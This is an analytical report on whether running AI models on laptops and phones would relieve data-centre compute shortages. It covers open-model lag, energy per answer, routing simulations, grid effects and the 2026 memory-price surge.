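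Inkling 2 Mini's benchmark scores show why such scores need checking. It beats Qwen3.8-27B, a newer relative of Migdał's favourite, on most published coding tests. But Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test of real coding work, because it read the code but didn't edit any files. The site recommends Inkling for quick research and agent work, and Qwen for heavy editing. This is only one test of one model, and a software update might fix the fault.

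### How far behind the open models are

Benchmarks across many models give a more systematic comparison, usually expressed as a lag in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

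These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November. The lags also leave out models that laboratories use internally, as Raschka points out. However, *How far behind are open models?* warns that the method may overstate the lags by favouring closed models. The first model to reach a given score has often had some luck, and benchmark organisations usually test more closed models than open ones.

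The lag depends heavily on what the benchmark measures. On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. The lag is longer on more specialised skills, at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for understanding photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

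The leading open models are too large for a laptop's memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026). A device has to store all of them, including the inactive ones. At 4 bits each, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, the combined memory of 12 Macs with 128 gigabytes each. A smaller model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 600 gigabytes. The largest consumer machines that Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention have 512 gigabytes.

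For models that people can run at home, the best estimate is Epoch AI's from August 2025. It considers a single RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory that then cost under $2,500. After setting aside about 9 gigabytes for the cache and other software, the card has room for about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits. The best models of that size trailed the frontier by these averages:

| Measure | Average lag |
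|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, one point below what OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Small models take longest to catch up with leading models on tests where people judge the answers. That fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than most of these figures suggest.

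If the same lag still held in December 2026, a gaming card could run a model as good as the best of December 2025 to June 2026. This is a guess, because Epoch AI has not published a newer estimate. Small models were catching up in 2025, when their scores in users' votes rose by 125 points a year and those of frontier models by 80. But answers have become longer, and longer answers need more memory. With 20,000 tokens in the cache instead of 8,000, the RTX 5090 has room for only about 25 billion parameters.

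Laptops and phones lag further behind. By the same formula, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold a model of about 12 billion parameters, but only if it ran nothing else. No one has published an estimate of the lag for such machines.

### Tasks that suit a device

Everyday chat and short pieces of writing are the safest tasks to move to a device. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B had a pass rate of 85% to 93% on WildChat prompts, depending on the field of work. Its lowest score was in arts, design, sports, entertainment and media, which made up nearly half of the prompts. A model that fits on a laptop with 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory, such as GPT-OSS-20B, does somewhat worse but is still useful. Models that fit on such a laptop also answer general-knowledge questions fairly well, scoring 73% to 78% on MMLU Pro.

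A person's profession is a poor guide to whether a small model will be enough. In engineering, at least one small model could answer 98.9% of the chat prompts but only 40.8% of the reasoning questions. In business and finance, the figures were 97.8% and 55.3%. An engineer can safely ask a small model to improve an e-mail, but should check its load calculations or send them to a larger model.

Closed models keep a clear lead on hard reasoning. On NaturalReasoning, GPT-5 scored 82.9% and the best small model 67.3%, a gap of 15.6 points (the paper gives 5.6, apparently by mistake). Small models are also improving more slowly on the hardest reasoning questions. The best small models went from solving 8% to 32% in two years on questions that only a model with more than 20 billion parameters could solve in 2025. They reached 93% on comparably difficult chat prompts.

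Coding falls in between. Models that fit on a good laptop can explain code and help with small changes, and Migdał's experience suggests the best of them are pleasant to work with. They are less reliable at finishing a job alone, as the TerminalBenchV2 scores and Inkling 2 Mini's unedited files show.

Long agent sessions suit personal devices least. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes, so a session with 128,000 tokens would need more than 100 gigabytes on top of the model. Newer models can store their caches more compactly, but prefill would still take a long time on a laptop chip. Epoch AI also expects the shortage in data centres to be worst for these sessions.

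## What moving requests to devices would save

Each request that a laptop answers is one fewer for a data centre. But the laptop may use more electricity than the data centre would have, and the requests that a device can handle well may take up very little of a provider's capacity.

### Energy per answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on Apple's M4 Max and on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, sending each chip one request at a time. Their main measure, intelligence per watt, divides average accuracy by average power draw. A second measure divides accuracy by the energy used for a whole answer, in joules (one watt for one second). The B200 did 1.4 times better per watt and, because it also finished sooner, 1.6 to 2.3 times better per joule.

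Batching widens the gap. Multiplying the last range by the 11- to 20-fold gain from batches of 64 would put the data centre ahead by a factor of 18 to 46. For two models there are enough figures to be more exact. Dividing a model's accuracy by its accuracy per joule gives the energy per request:

| Model | M4 Max, one request | B200, one request | B200, batch of 64 | M4 Max compared with batched B200 |
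|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1 kJ | 6.4 kJ | 0.55 kJ | 28 times as much |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.9 kJ | 10.6 kJ | 0.54 kJ | 31 times as much |

In a batch, the much better GPT-OSS-120B takes no more energy per request than Qwen3-8B, so a provider could offer the stronger model without using more electricity. Users would hardly notice the batching, because the power figures imply that the B200 took about 40 seconds to finish all 64 requests, while the Mac took about 43 seconds for one.

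The Mac's figures in this comparison look doubtful. Its scores for Qwen3-8B imply an average draw of about 350 watts, more than the B200 drew on single requests. Yet Saad-Falcon and colleagues say elsewhere that the hardware they tested ranges from 145 to 1,000 watts, and the lower figure seems to be the Mac's. Vinjam and Narukulla assume only 40 watts for the same chip. If the Mac drew 145 watts for the same length of time, it would use 11 times as much energy as the batched B200, and at 40 watts it would use three times as much.

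The measurements also leave out much of each machine, covering only the AI chip on Nvidia's hardware and only the graphics part of the processor on the Mac. Software readings of this kind can be off by 10% to 15%.

The missing parts add more to the data centre's energy use than to the Mac's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows 1,453 watts of computing equipment for each H200, a chip rated at 700 watts. Cooling and other building loads multiply that by 1.1 to 1.7, so the whole facility may draw 2.3 to 3.5 times as much power as its chips. If the same holds for the B200, a batched answer from Qwen3-8B would take about 1.3 to 1.9 kilojoules. The Mac would still use around ten times as much energy if it drew 350 watts, and around four times as much at 145 watts. At 40 watts, the two would use roughly the same amount, before counting the Mac's fans, memory and power supply.

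These figures exclude manufacturing. Running AI on a laptop someone already owns requires no new hardware, but a 128-gigabyte machine bought to run AI has to be made, and it will probably sit idle for most of the day. Data-centre chips also have to be made, but many people share each one.

Phones may use less energy per request than Macs. On a smaller set of requests, an iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits drew 9.5 watts for 36.8 seconds, or about 350 joules per request. The Mac drew 240 watts for 3.5 seconds, or 840 joules. The phone's answers were less accurate, and the researchers did not run these requests in batches on a data-centre chip. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, a batched server used less energy than the phones.

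Agent tasks show why energy per answer is a better guide than power. On the two agent benchmarks, the Mac beat a server with eight H100s on accuracy per watt because eight large chips draw more power than one Mac. But the Mac was so much slower that it used 2.2 to 3.3 times as much energy per task. The server ran without batching in these tests, so its energy advantage would be larger in normal service.

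### How fast a device can answer

Speed also limits what people will do on a device, since anyone who finds the laptop too slow can go back to the data centre. During decode, memory bandwidth sets the limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 7.6 gigabytes at 4 bits. The M4 Max that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested can read 546 gigabytes per second, so its limit is 546 ÷ 7.6, or about 72 tokens per second. At 16 bits the same model takes up 28 gigabytes, and the limit falls to about 20.

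Rearranging the formula gives the largest model that a device can run at an acceptable speed. At 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI considers the minimum, the Mac can read 15.6 gigabytes per token, enough for about 29 billion active parameters at 4 bits. An iPhone 16 Pro, with a bandwidth of 60 gigabytes per second, can read 1.7 gigabytes per token, enough for about 3 billion parameters. That is close to the size of the larger Gemini Nano model, so phone makers seem to have chosen models roughly as large as the hardware permits.

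At 72 tokens per second, the Mac would produce a 500-token answer in about seven seconds, though real speeds are lower. A model that reasons at length before answering can take much longer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, which would take the Mac more than seven and a half minutes at the same speed.

A B200 has nearly 15 times the Mac's memory bandwidth but was only about 1.7 times as fast on single requests to Qwen3-8B, so something other than bandwidth limited its speed.

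### The routing simulation

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report large energy savings from using devices, which is surprising if devices use more energy for the same answer. They estimated the savings by simulating hybrid routing for 80.2 million requests over 24 hours. In the baseline, Qwen3-235B answers all of them on H200s in batches of 16. In the alternative, four small models on M4 Max machines, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-OSS-20B, answer the requests they can handle, and Qwen3-235B answers the rest.

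| Router | Energy saved | Compute saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| 80% accurate | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| 60% accurate | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The researchers attribute the savings mainly to the smaller models, "not a hardware efficiency advantage". A small model does less arithmetic and reads less memory for each token, wherever it runs.

The second row of the table is the first multiplied by 0.8, because the simulation assumes that a misrouted request goes to Qwen3-235B and only the saving on that request is lost. Real routers also send some hard requests to small models. The user then gets a bad answer, or notices and asks the large model as well, so both models do the work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call 80% accuracy a realistic target and cite earlier routers that reached 70% to 85%, but a router with 80% accuracy would probably save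 less than 64.3%.

The 80.4% energy saving is also suspiciously close to the 80.7% share of requests that moved to devices. If all requests had used the same amount of energy in the data centre, the devices would have used only 0.3% of the original total. Each device answer would then take about 1/270 of the energy of an answer from Qwen3-235B. The Mac needed 15 kilojoules per answer with Qwen3-8B, so at that ratio an answer from Qwen3-235B would have to take more than a kilowatt-hour, enough to run an H200 at full power for an hour and a half. The simulation therefore seems to leave out most of the energy that the devices use, or to measure it in some other way.

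Separate results for the two kinds of request only partly clear this up. For chat, small models could answer 98.4% of the prompts and saved 89.4% of the energy. These figures imply that a small model's answer takes about a tenth of the energy of a large one's, which is believable. For reasoning questions, small models could answer only 63.0% of the questions, yet the energy saving was 67.8%. This could happen if the small models also handled the questions that Qwen3-235B gets wrong, since sending those to the large model would not improve accuracy.

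Saad-Falcon and colleagues calculated the cost column from OpenRouter's token prices, which are for models that run in data centres. They list Qwen3-8B at 13.8 cents per million output tokens and Qwen3-235B at 88 cents. The 73.8% is therefore what a customer would save by renting smaller models, and it excludes the price of a Mac and the electricity to run it.

### The same small models in a data centre

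The simulation changes both the size of the model and where it runs. Separating the two effects would require a third case, in which the provider sends easy requests to the same small models in its own data centre and processes them in batches. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not run that case, but their prices allow a rough estimate of it.

An output token from Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-20B cost about 16% as much as one from Qwen3-235B. If that also reflects the difference in chip time, and small models take 80.7% of the requests, the provider's work falls from 100 units to

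19.3 + 0.16 × 80.7 = 32.2 units.

The provider saves 68% without moving any requests to devices. Moving the same requests to laptops saves the last 12.9 units and brings the total to 81%. Most of the savings come from no longer using a very large model for easy questions.

Providers already do some of this, as Heim's account of ChatGPT's Auto setting shows. If a provider routes requests as well as the one in this example, moving four-fifths of its chats to devices would free only 40% of the chip time it uses for chat (12.9 of 32.2 units), because the chats that move need less chip time than those that stay.

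The provider's own small models probably use the least energy of the three options, given the table for the B200. But a provider that has run out of chips, or out of power at a particular site, gains from every request that goes elsewhere, even if a laptop uses ten times as much electricity to answer it. The electricity comes through a household's existing connection, and the household pays for it. Someone who sent 30 requests a day to a Mac at 15 kilojoules each would use about 125 watt-hours a day, roughly as much as a 5-watt lamp left on all day. That adds very little to one home's electricity use and doesn't require a new substation.

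### The claim of 19 terawatt-hours a year

Vinjam and Narukulla claim that serving a billion daily users entirely on local hardware would save much more, about 19 terawatt-hours a year, the output of two large nuclear reactors. They assume a model with 70 billion parameters and 30 requests per person per day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output.

The claim rests on a comparison of energy per request on different hardware. The paper gives the results in milliwatt-hours, but its own arithmetic gives watt-hours. More seriously, it treats shared hardware inconsistently. It calculates that an H100 shared by 32 users takes 0.103 watt-hours for each user's request, then multiplies this by 32 and lists the total, 3.3. For office workstations, it instead divides by the number of users.

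Dividing the energy by the number of users is wrong there too, if the speeds are what they appear to be. The paper lists a speed of 380 tokens per second for an AMD MI300X shared by ten people. That chip can read 5.3 terabytes per second, and the model fills 38 gigabytes, so no single user could get more than about 139 tokens per second. The 380 must therefore be the total for all ten users, which means each request uses the full 0.78 watt-hours. The same reasoning applies to the other workstation.

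| Hardware | Users | Wh per request, as published | Wh per request, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, cloud | 1 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| 1 H100, cloud | 32 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| 1 MI300X, office | 10 | 0.078 | 0.78 |
| 2 RTX 4090s, office | 4 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| M4 Max, personal | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The M4 Max figure is about right only because two errors cancel out. The paper uses a speed of 32 tokens per second, three times the limit it calculates earlier, but applies that speed to the input as well as the output. A chip processes input much faster than it generates output, and generating 500 output tokens at the correct speed would take about the same 47 seconds.

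On the recalculated figures, the shared H100 uses a fifth as much energy as the Mac. A billion users would send about 11 trillion requests a year. Those requests would use 1.1 terawatt-hours on shared H100s, or 2.6 to 4.0 with the allowance for servers and cooling, compared with 5.7 on personal M4 Max machines. Moving them to personal machines would therefore increase energy use by roughly 2 or 3 terawatt-hours a year instead of saving 19.

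The published cloud total of 21.9 terawatt-hours does not follow from the table either. It works out to 2 watt-hours per request, which matches neither cloud figure. Vinjam and Narukulla also write that serving a billion users would take about 35,000 H100s. Running those chips at full power all year would use only 0.2 terawatt-hours, a hundredth of the published total.

The argument for a saving is that personal devices are idle most of the time, while data centres run near peak power continuously. An idle laptop does waste little energy, but a data-centre chip running near peak power is usually serving a large batch of requests, which share that power. The argument would be stronger against data centres that keep half-empty servers running to handle the busiest hour of the day.

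### Spreading the load on the grid

Moving AI work to personal devices could help the electricity grid even if it doesn't reduce total electricity use, because data centres concentrate demand in a few places. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) compares areas near AI data centres with other areas before and after the release of large models. It estimates that the releases led to more fossil-fuel generation and poorer power quality near the data centres. It also estimates that they raised wholesale prices by 25% in the worst-affected zone of PJM, a large regional electricity market in the eastern United States, and by under 2% in another zone.

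The same study is one of the few to simulate "edge" inference on a national grid. Golden and colleagues move inference from the largest companies' sites to smaller data centres closer to where people live, not to phones or laptops. In their simulation, the extra demand in a zone falls from 162 megawatt-hours per hour to 4. It falls this far because the load is spread over many zones, so total energy use does not fall 40-fold.

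Devices would spread the load even more thinly, with little effect on any one neighbourhood. But they could not batch requests as the smaller data centres could, so total electricity use would probably rise. Data centres can also protect the grid by generating their own electricity on site. In the same study, power quality improved around those that did, though only 87 of about 12,500 facilities could.

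The estimates are indirect because Golden and colleagues could not see what each data centre was running. They mostly used release dates to infer when companies trained and served their models, but a company may train a model somewhere else or long before releasing it.

### From requests to capacity

A figure such as 80% of requests says little about capacity until it is converted into chip time. Three shares determine the result:

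capacity freed = share of chat computing that moves × chat's share of serving × serving's share of all computing.

The last of these is the best documented. In the Scientific American interview, Heim cites reports that about 60% of computing at AI companies went to research and development. Using reporting by The Information, Epoch AI calculated a similar share for Anthropic in 2025, with $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for serving them. These figures are based on projections Anthropic made near the end of the year. OpenAI's share was probably higher in 2024, at about three-quarters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing that year, out of a reported $6.8 billion spent on cloud computing. Less than a tenth of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments and on models that were never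 released.

Chat's share of serving compute is much harder to find. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending separates research from other computing, but does not divide that other computing between chats and agents. By its estimate of world supply, the same chips can serve 40 times as many requests with 8,000 tokens of input as with 128,000. If every agent step had the longer input and every chat request the shorter, chats would make up 10% of serving compute when agents sent a little under a fifth of requests. Long sessions take less compute than this when they reuse stored caches. If an agent step used only ten times as much compute as a chat request, agents would have to send nearly half of all requests for chat's share to fall to 10%.

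As an illustration, and not an estimate, suppose that chats take 10% of serving, serving takes 40% of all computing, and 80% of the chat work moves to devices. Then

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.032,

so about 3% of the company's capacity becomes free. The next table shows how the result changes with the two uncertain shares, still assuming that 80% of the chat work moves.

| Chat's share of serving | Serving is 25% of computing | Serving is 40% | Serving is 60% |
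|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 24% |

The right-hand column may be closer to the truth for late 2026 than the 2025 split implies. In 2025, serving cost Anthropic about 60% of its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, all of its computing and infrastructure cost only 58% of revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. If serving still took 60% of revenue, nothing would be left for research. Serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue, or research now gets a smaller share, and probably both. If serving had fallen to 30% of revenue, for example, it would make up about half of the company's computing.

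The assumption that 80% of the chat work moves is generous, because that coverage was found on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, and not every user has such a machine. It also depends on the chats that move using as much chip time, on average, as those that stay. If a provider already sends easy questions to small models, 80% of chats might account for only 40% of the chip time for chat, which would halve every number in the table.

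Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A 3% saving would be a little over 50,000 chips, about as many as Anthropic gave up in November when it let a single lease expire. Epoch AI also thinks the five best-equipped developers together use less than half of the world's AI chips, so a 3% saving across all five would be less than 1.5% of the world's supply.

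Moving requests to devices may save more at busy times than averages suggest. Training runs day and night while chat use varies, so chats must take up a larger share of the chips during the weekday peak hours when Anthropic tightened its limits. A provider that rations only at peak hours might be able to stop rationing if fairly few requests moved to devices during those hours. Nobody has published the hourly figures needed to estimate how many.

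### Whether freed capacity would stay free

The savings are also small compared with the industry's growth. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing power that Li found, freeing 3% of capacity equals about 12 days of growth, and freeing the 24% in the last cell of the table equals three and a half months. Moving chats to devices would free this capacity only once, and growth in the remaining demand would then use it up.

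Other work would probably fill the freed capacity even sooner. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the cost of computing was falling, but usage was rising so fast that total spending still went up. It called this a case of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Cheaper AI attracts new uses, which can take up more computing than the efficiency saved.

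In a shortage the mechanism is simpler, because companies already have new uses for any computing that is freed. Axios concluded that even record spending by the large cloud companies would not buy enough computing to meet demand. Heim describes AI companies as constantly trading off research against serving customers. If chats moved from the data centre to personal devices, a research team waiting for chips could start its next experiment the same day.

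Anthropic's spending in the autumn shows how much the company wanted extra capacity. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the total at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. About $5 billion of the quarter's total was for short-term commitments, which TMTPost reports cost much more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A company that pays such a premium is unlikely to leave chips idle. It might use the freed capacity to give up its most expensive rentals, but someone else would then rent those chips.

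This defeats the purpose if the goal is for AI to use less electricity, because the data centre's chips stay as busy as before and the laptops use additional power. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that efficient local models will encourage people to leave agents running all the time and so raise total energy use, but they did not try to measure it.

Moving requests to devices eases the shortage for other users when the provider uses the freed chips for their requests. For example, a programmer whose agent keeps hitting a quota gains if a million casual users run their questions on their own devices and the provider gives the programmer the freed capacity. But casual users have no say in how the provider uses that capacity, and it could instead go to the provider's researchers, who were probably already using more than half of the computing when the reports Heim cites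 came out.

Under a flat fee, part of what light users pay covers the cost of running other people's agents. If light users cancelled because a free model on a laptop was good enough, the provider would lose a good deal of revenue, but its workload would barely fall. It may then raise prices or tighten quotas for the remaining subscribers. People who kept paying and used a local model only when the service was busy would not cause this problem.

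## How the memory shortage affects personal devices

A device can take over requests only if it has enough memory to hold a model. In 2026, AI data centres bought so much memory that phones and PCs became more expensive, and some manufacturers put less memory into new devices. The market research firm IDC did not expect the shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, according to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

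### Why data centres and phones compete for the same memory

DRAM, the working memory that holds a model while it runs, comes in several forms. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM. Server processors and many PCs use DDR5, while phones and thin laptops use a low-power version, LPDDR.

The same few companies make all of these. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 88% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows that they also share the entire HBM market.

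These companies can shift production towards whichever type of memory earns the most. In January, Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that Samsung, SK hynix and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT were moving from older types of phone memory to DDR5 for servers. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reports that by September, suppliers were prioritising data centres over PC and phone makers, and buyers were switching to smaller memory modules to save money.

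Revenue from LPDDR rose by almost 400% in a year and revenue from DDR by 500%, while HBM revenue nearly doubled, so HBM is not the main reason phones became more expensive. Counterpoint attributes the growth in LPDDR and DDR to AI agents, which give the ordinary processors in a data centre more to do. Data centres used to install one such processor for every four AI chips. They now install one for every two, and may come to install equal numbers. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, each of these processors has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, as much as nearly 200 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

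### What happened to memory prices

DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier. TrendForce's separate estimates show nearly the same growth, from $41.4 billion (*Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) to $192.6 billion (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026).

News reports often pair the 369% year-over-year rise in DRAM revenue with a 4% rise in shipments, but the 4% is growth over the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). This pairing makes the price increase look bigger than it was. Counterpoint had projected that production would grow 24% in 2026. If shipments grew that much over the year, the average price rose about 3.8-fold, from 50 cents per gigabit to $1.90.

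Chip prices support this estimate. A common 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $8.70 in October 2025, or 54 cents per gigabit, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. By September 2026 it cost $48, or $3 per gigabit, so PC makers who paid that price faced a steeper increase than average.

Flash memory, which keeps files stored when a device is off, has also become more expensive. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports that revenue grew about fivefold in a year while the number of bits sold grew 14%, so the price per bit rose about 4.4-fold.

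IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of DRAM and flash capacity. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) attributes that entire half to AI customers. Large phone makers may also have supply agreements, which would make AI's share somewhat smaller.

By the end of the year, prices were still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. About half of all purchases came under long-term contracts with price caps, and PC and phone makers could hardly afford further increases. New factories take years to build, and SemiAnalysis adds that manufacturers then need a long time to get production running well. IDC expects much of the new capacity to go to AI and servers first.

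### Fewer and more expensive devices

IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026, to 1.09 billion, and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, which would be the first annual total below a billion since 2012. It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million, the fewest since 2005. According to 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), PC prices rose about 20% in the first three quarters of 2026, and IDC forecasts that they will rise another 15.7% in 2027.

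IDC also forecasts that the average phone will cost $682 in 2027, up from $586 in 2026 and about $455 in 2025. Part of this increase comes from manufacturers selling fewer cheap phones. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped 533 million phones under $200 in 2025 and that IDC expects only 180 million in 2027. If those phones cost $150 on average, this drop would raise the overall average to about $577 even if no phone's price changed, which is roughly half of the forecast increase from 2025 to 2027. The other half would come from people paying more for similar phones.

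IDC revised these forecasts several times:

| Forecast made in | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 | Phone shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, pessimistic case | −5% | – | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +1.9% |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | – |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | $586 | −12.6% |

The first row comes from Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*, and the February shipment figures come from IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026). The May and August figures for 2026 are in Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. The 3% is calculated from Gangwar's report that IDC cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones between August and December.

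IDC's forecasts of 2026 shipments were fairly accurate from February on, though August's was too pessimistic. Its forecasts for 2027 were much less accurate. In February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and phone sales to recover slightly that year. By December, IDC expected a second double-digit fall in sales and had delayed its forecast of relief by more than a year. The December figures for 2026 are unlikely to change much because they rest mostly on past sales. The $682 figure and the 2028 date for relief could easily change again, and so far IDC has mostly erred by expecting the shortage to end too soon.

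### How much memory a model needs

The memory that a model's parameters need is

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

At 4 bits per parameter, a model's weights take up half a gigabyte per billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the scaling factors stored with compressed models add about 8%.

The cache for the context comes on top. For each token, a model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 8 sets of 128 keys and 128 values each, so at 2 bytes per number a token takes

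2 × 40 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 bytes.

A context of 8,000 tokens therefore needs about 1.3 gigabytes, and one of 32,000 tokens needs 5.2. The table is based on 1.3 gigabytes of context for every model, and on the operating system and other programs taking 4 gigabytes on a phone and 6 on a computer. The last two columns give the cost of the DRAM for the model and its context at 50 cents and $1.90 per gigabit.

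| Parameters | Model at 4 bits | With context | With other software | Device | DRAM cost, autumn 2025 | DRAM cost, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.6 GB | 2.9 GB | 7 GB | 8 GB phone | $12 | $44 |
| 14 billion | 7.6 GB | 8.9 GB | 15 GB | 16 GB laptop, barely | $36 | $135 |
| 120 billion | 65 GB | 66 GB | 72 GB | 128 GB desktop | $264 | $1,005 |

Epoch AI's larger allowance for the cache would rule out the 16-gigabyte laptop. Even by the table's estimate, the laptop's owner would have to close most other programs to run the model. A machine with 24 or 32 gigabytes has more room for a model of this size.

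Phones are close to the limit as well, and the shortage may push new ones below it. IDC expected in February that a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory might be replaced by one with 8 at the same price. Because other software and the model's context also take up memory, the new phone would have room for about 5 billion parameters instead of nearly 13 billion. The loss is smaller in practice, because a 13-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would run slowly on a phone. But having less memory also rules out models that store many parameters and use only a few at a time, which suit phones best. IDC warned that PCs with less memory would also be less able to run local models and handle long contexts.

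### Machines sold for local AI

Several small computers, including Nvidia's DGX Spark and RTX Spark and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, come with up to 128 gigabytes of memory for people who want to run large models at home. The DGX Spark cost $3,999 when it went on sale in October 2025, before most of the rise in memory prices. At average prices, its 128 gigabytes would have cost about $510 then and $1,950 a year later. If Nvidia passed on only that increase, the computer's price would rise by more than a third.

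Even the original price equals almost 17 years of a $20-a-month subscription, or 20 months of a $200-a-month one. Such a machine therefore makes financial sense only for people who would otherwise pay for heavy use, but heavy users run agents, which it handles worst.

There is also not enough DRAM to give many people a machine like this. At $1.90 per gigabit, quarterly DRAM revenue of $200 billion corresponds to about 13 billion gigabytes. One hundred million machines with 128 gigabytes each would use nearly all of a quarter's output but serve only about a tenth as many people as ChatGPT does. Smaller upgrades are realistic, since raising the memory of every new PC from 16 to 32 gigabytes would take about 8% of world output.

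On a podcast in the autumn, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers, TechRadar reports. After a backlash, he said the remark had been taken out of context and wrote on X, "I want you to have so much RAM".

OpenAI needs that memory itself, but the remark has some technical basis. Batching saves memory as well as energy. In Epoch AI's example, about 870 simultaneous users share one 500-gigabyte copy of Kimi K2.6, or less than 0.6 gigabytes of parameters each. Someone who runs GPT-OSS-20B on a laptop needs 12 gigabytes for a much weaker model that is idle for most of the day. The real gap is narrower because data centres also need memory for caches, processors and spare capacity. Still, each new gigabyte can produce more answers in a data centre than on a personal device.

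### Using memory that people already own

Altman's objection does not apply to devices that people already own. Nobody is going to move the memory from millions of laptops into servers, so using it for AI does not deprive anyone else of it.

Nearly half a billion iPhones from 2025 and 2026 can probably hold an AI model with 3 billion parameters in memory. Apple ships about 250 million iPhones a year, and those introduced since autumn 2024 have at least 8 gigabytes of memory. Manufacturers also shipped roughly 480 million other phones priced above $200 in 2025, many of them with similar memory. For comparison, OpenAI serves around a billion users.

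So a large share of AI users could already run models of about 3 billion parameters, but models of this size answered only about four in ten test requests on an iPhone. Larger models need a PC. Manufacturers shipped about 550 million PCs in 2025 and 2026, and if half have 16 gigabytes of memory or more, 275 million could just about hold a model of 14 billion parameters. That share is a guess because IDC's totals do not separate PCs by memory. Companies also own many of these PCs and may not let employees install models on them.

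The shortage will slow growth in the number of devices capable of running AI models. IDC expects people to keep their phones and PCs for longer, so more of these devices will still have 2023 or 2024 levels of memory when better AI models come out.

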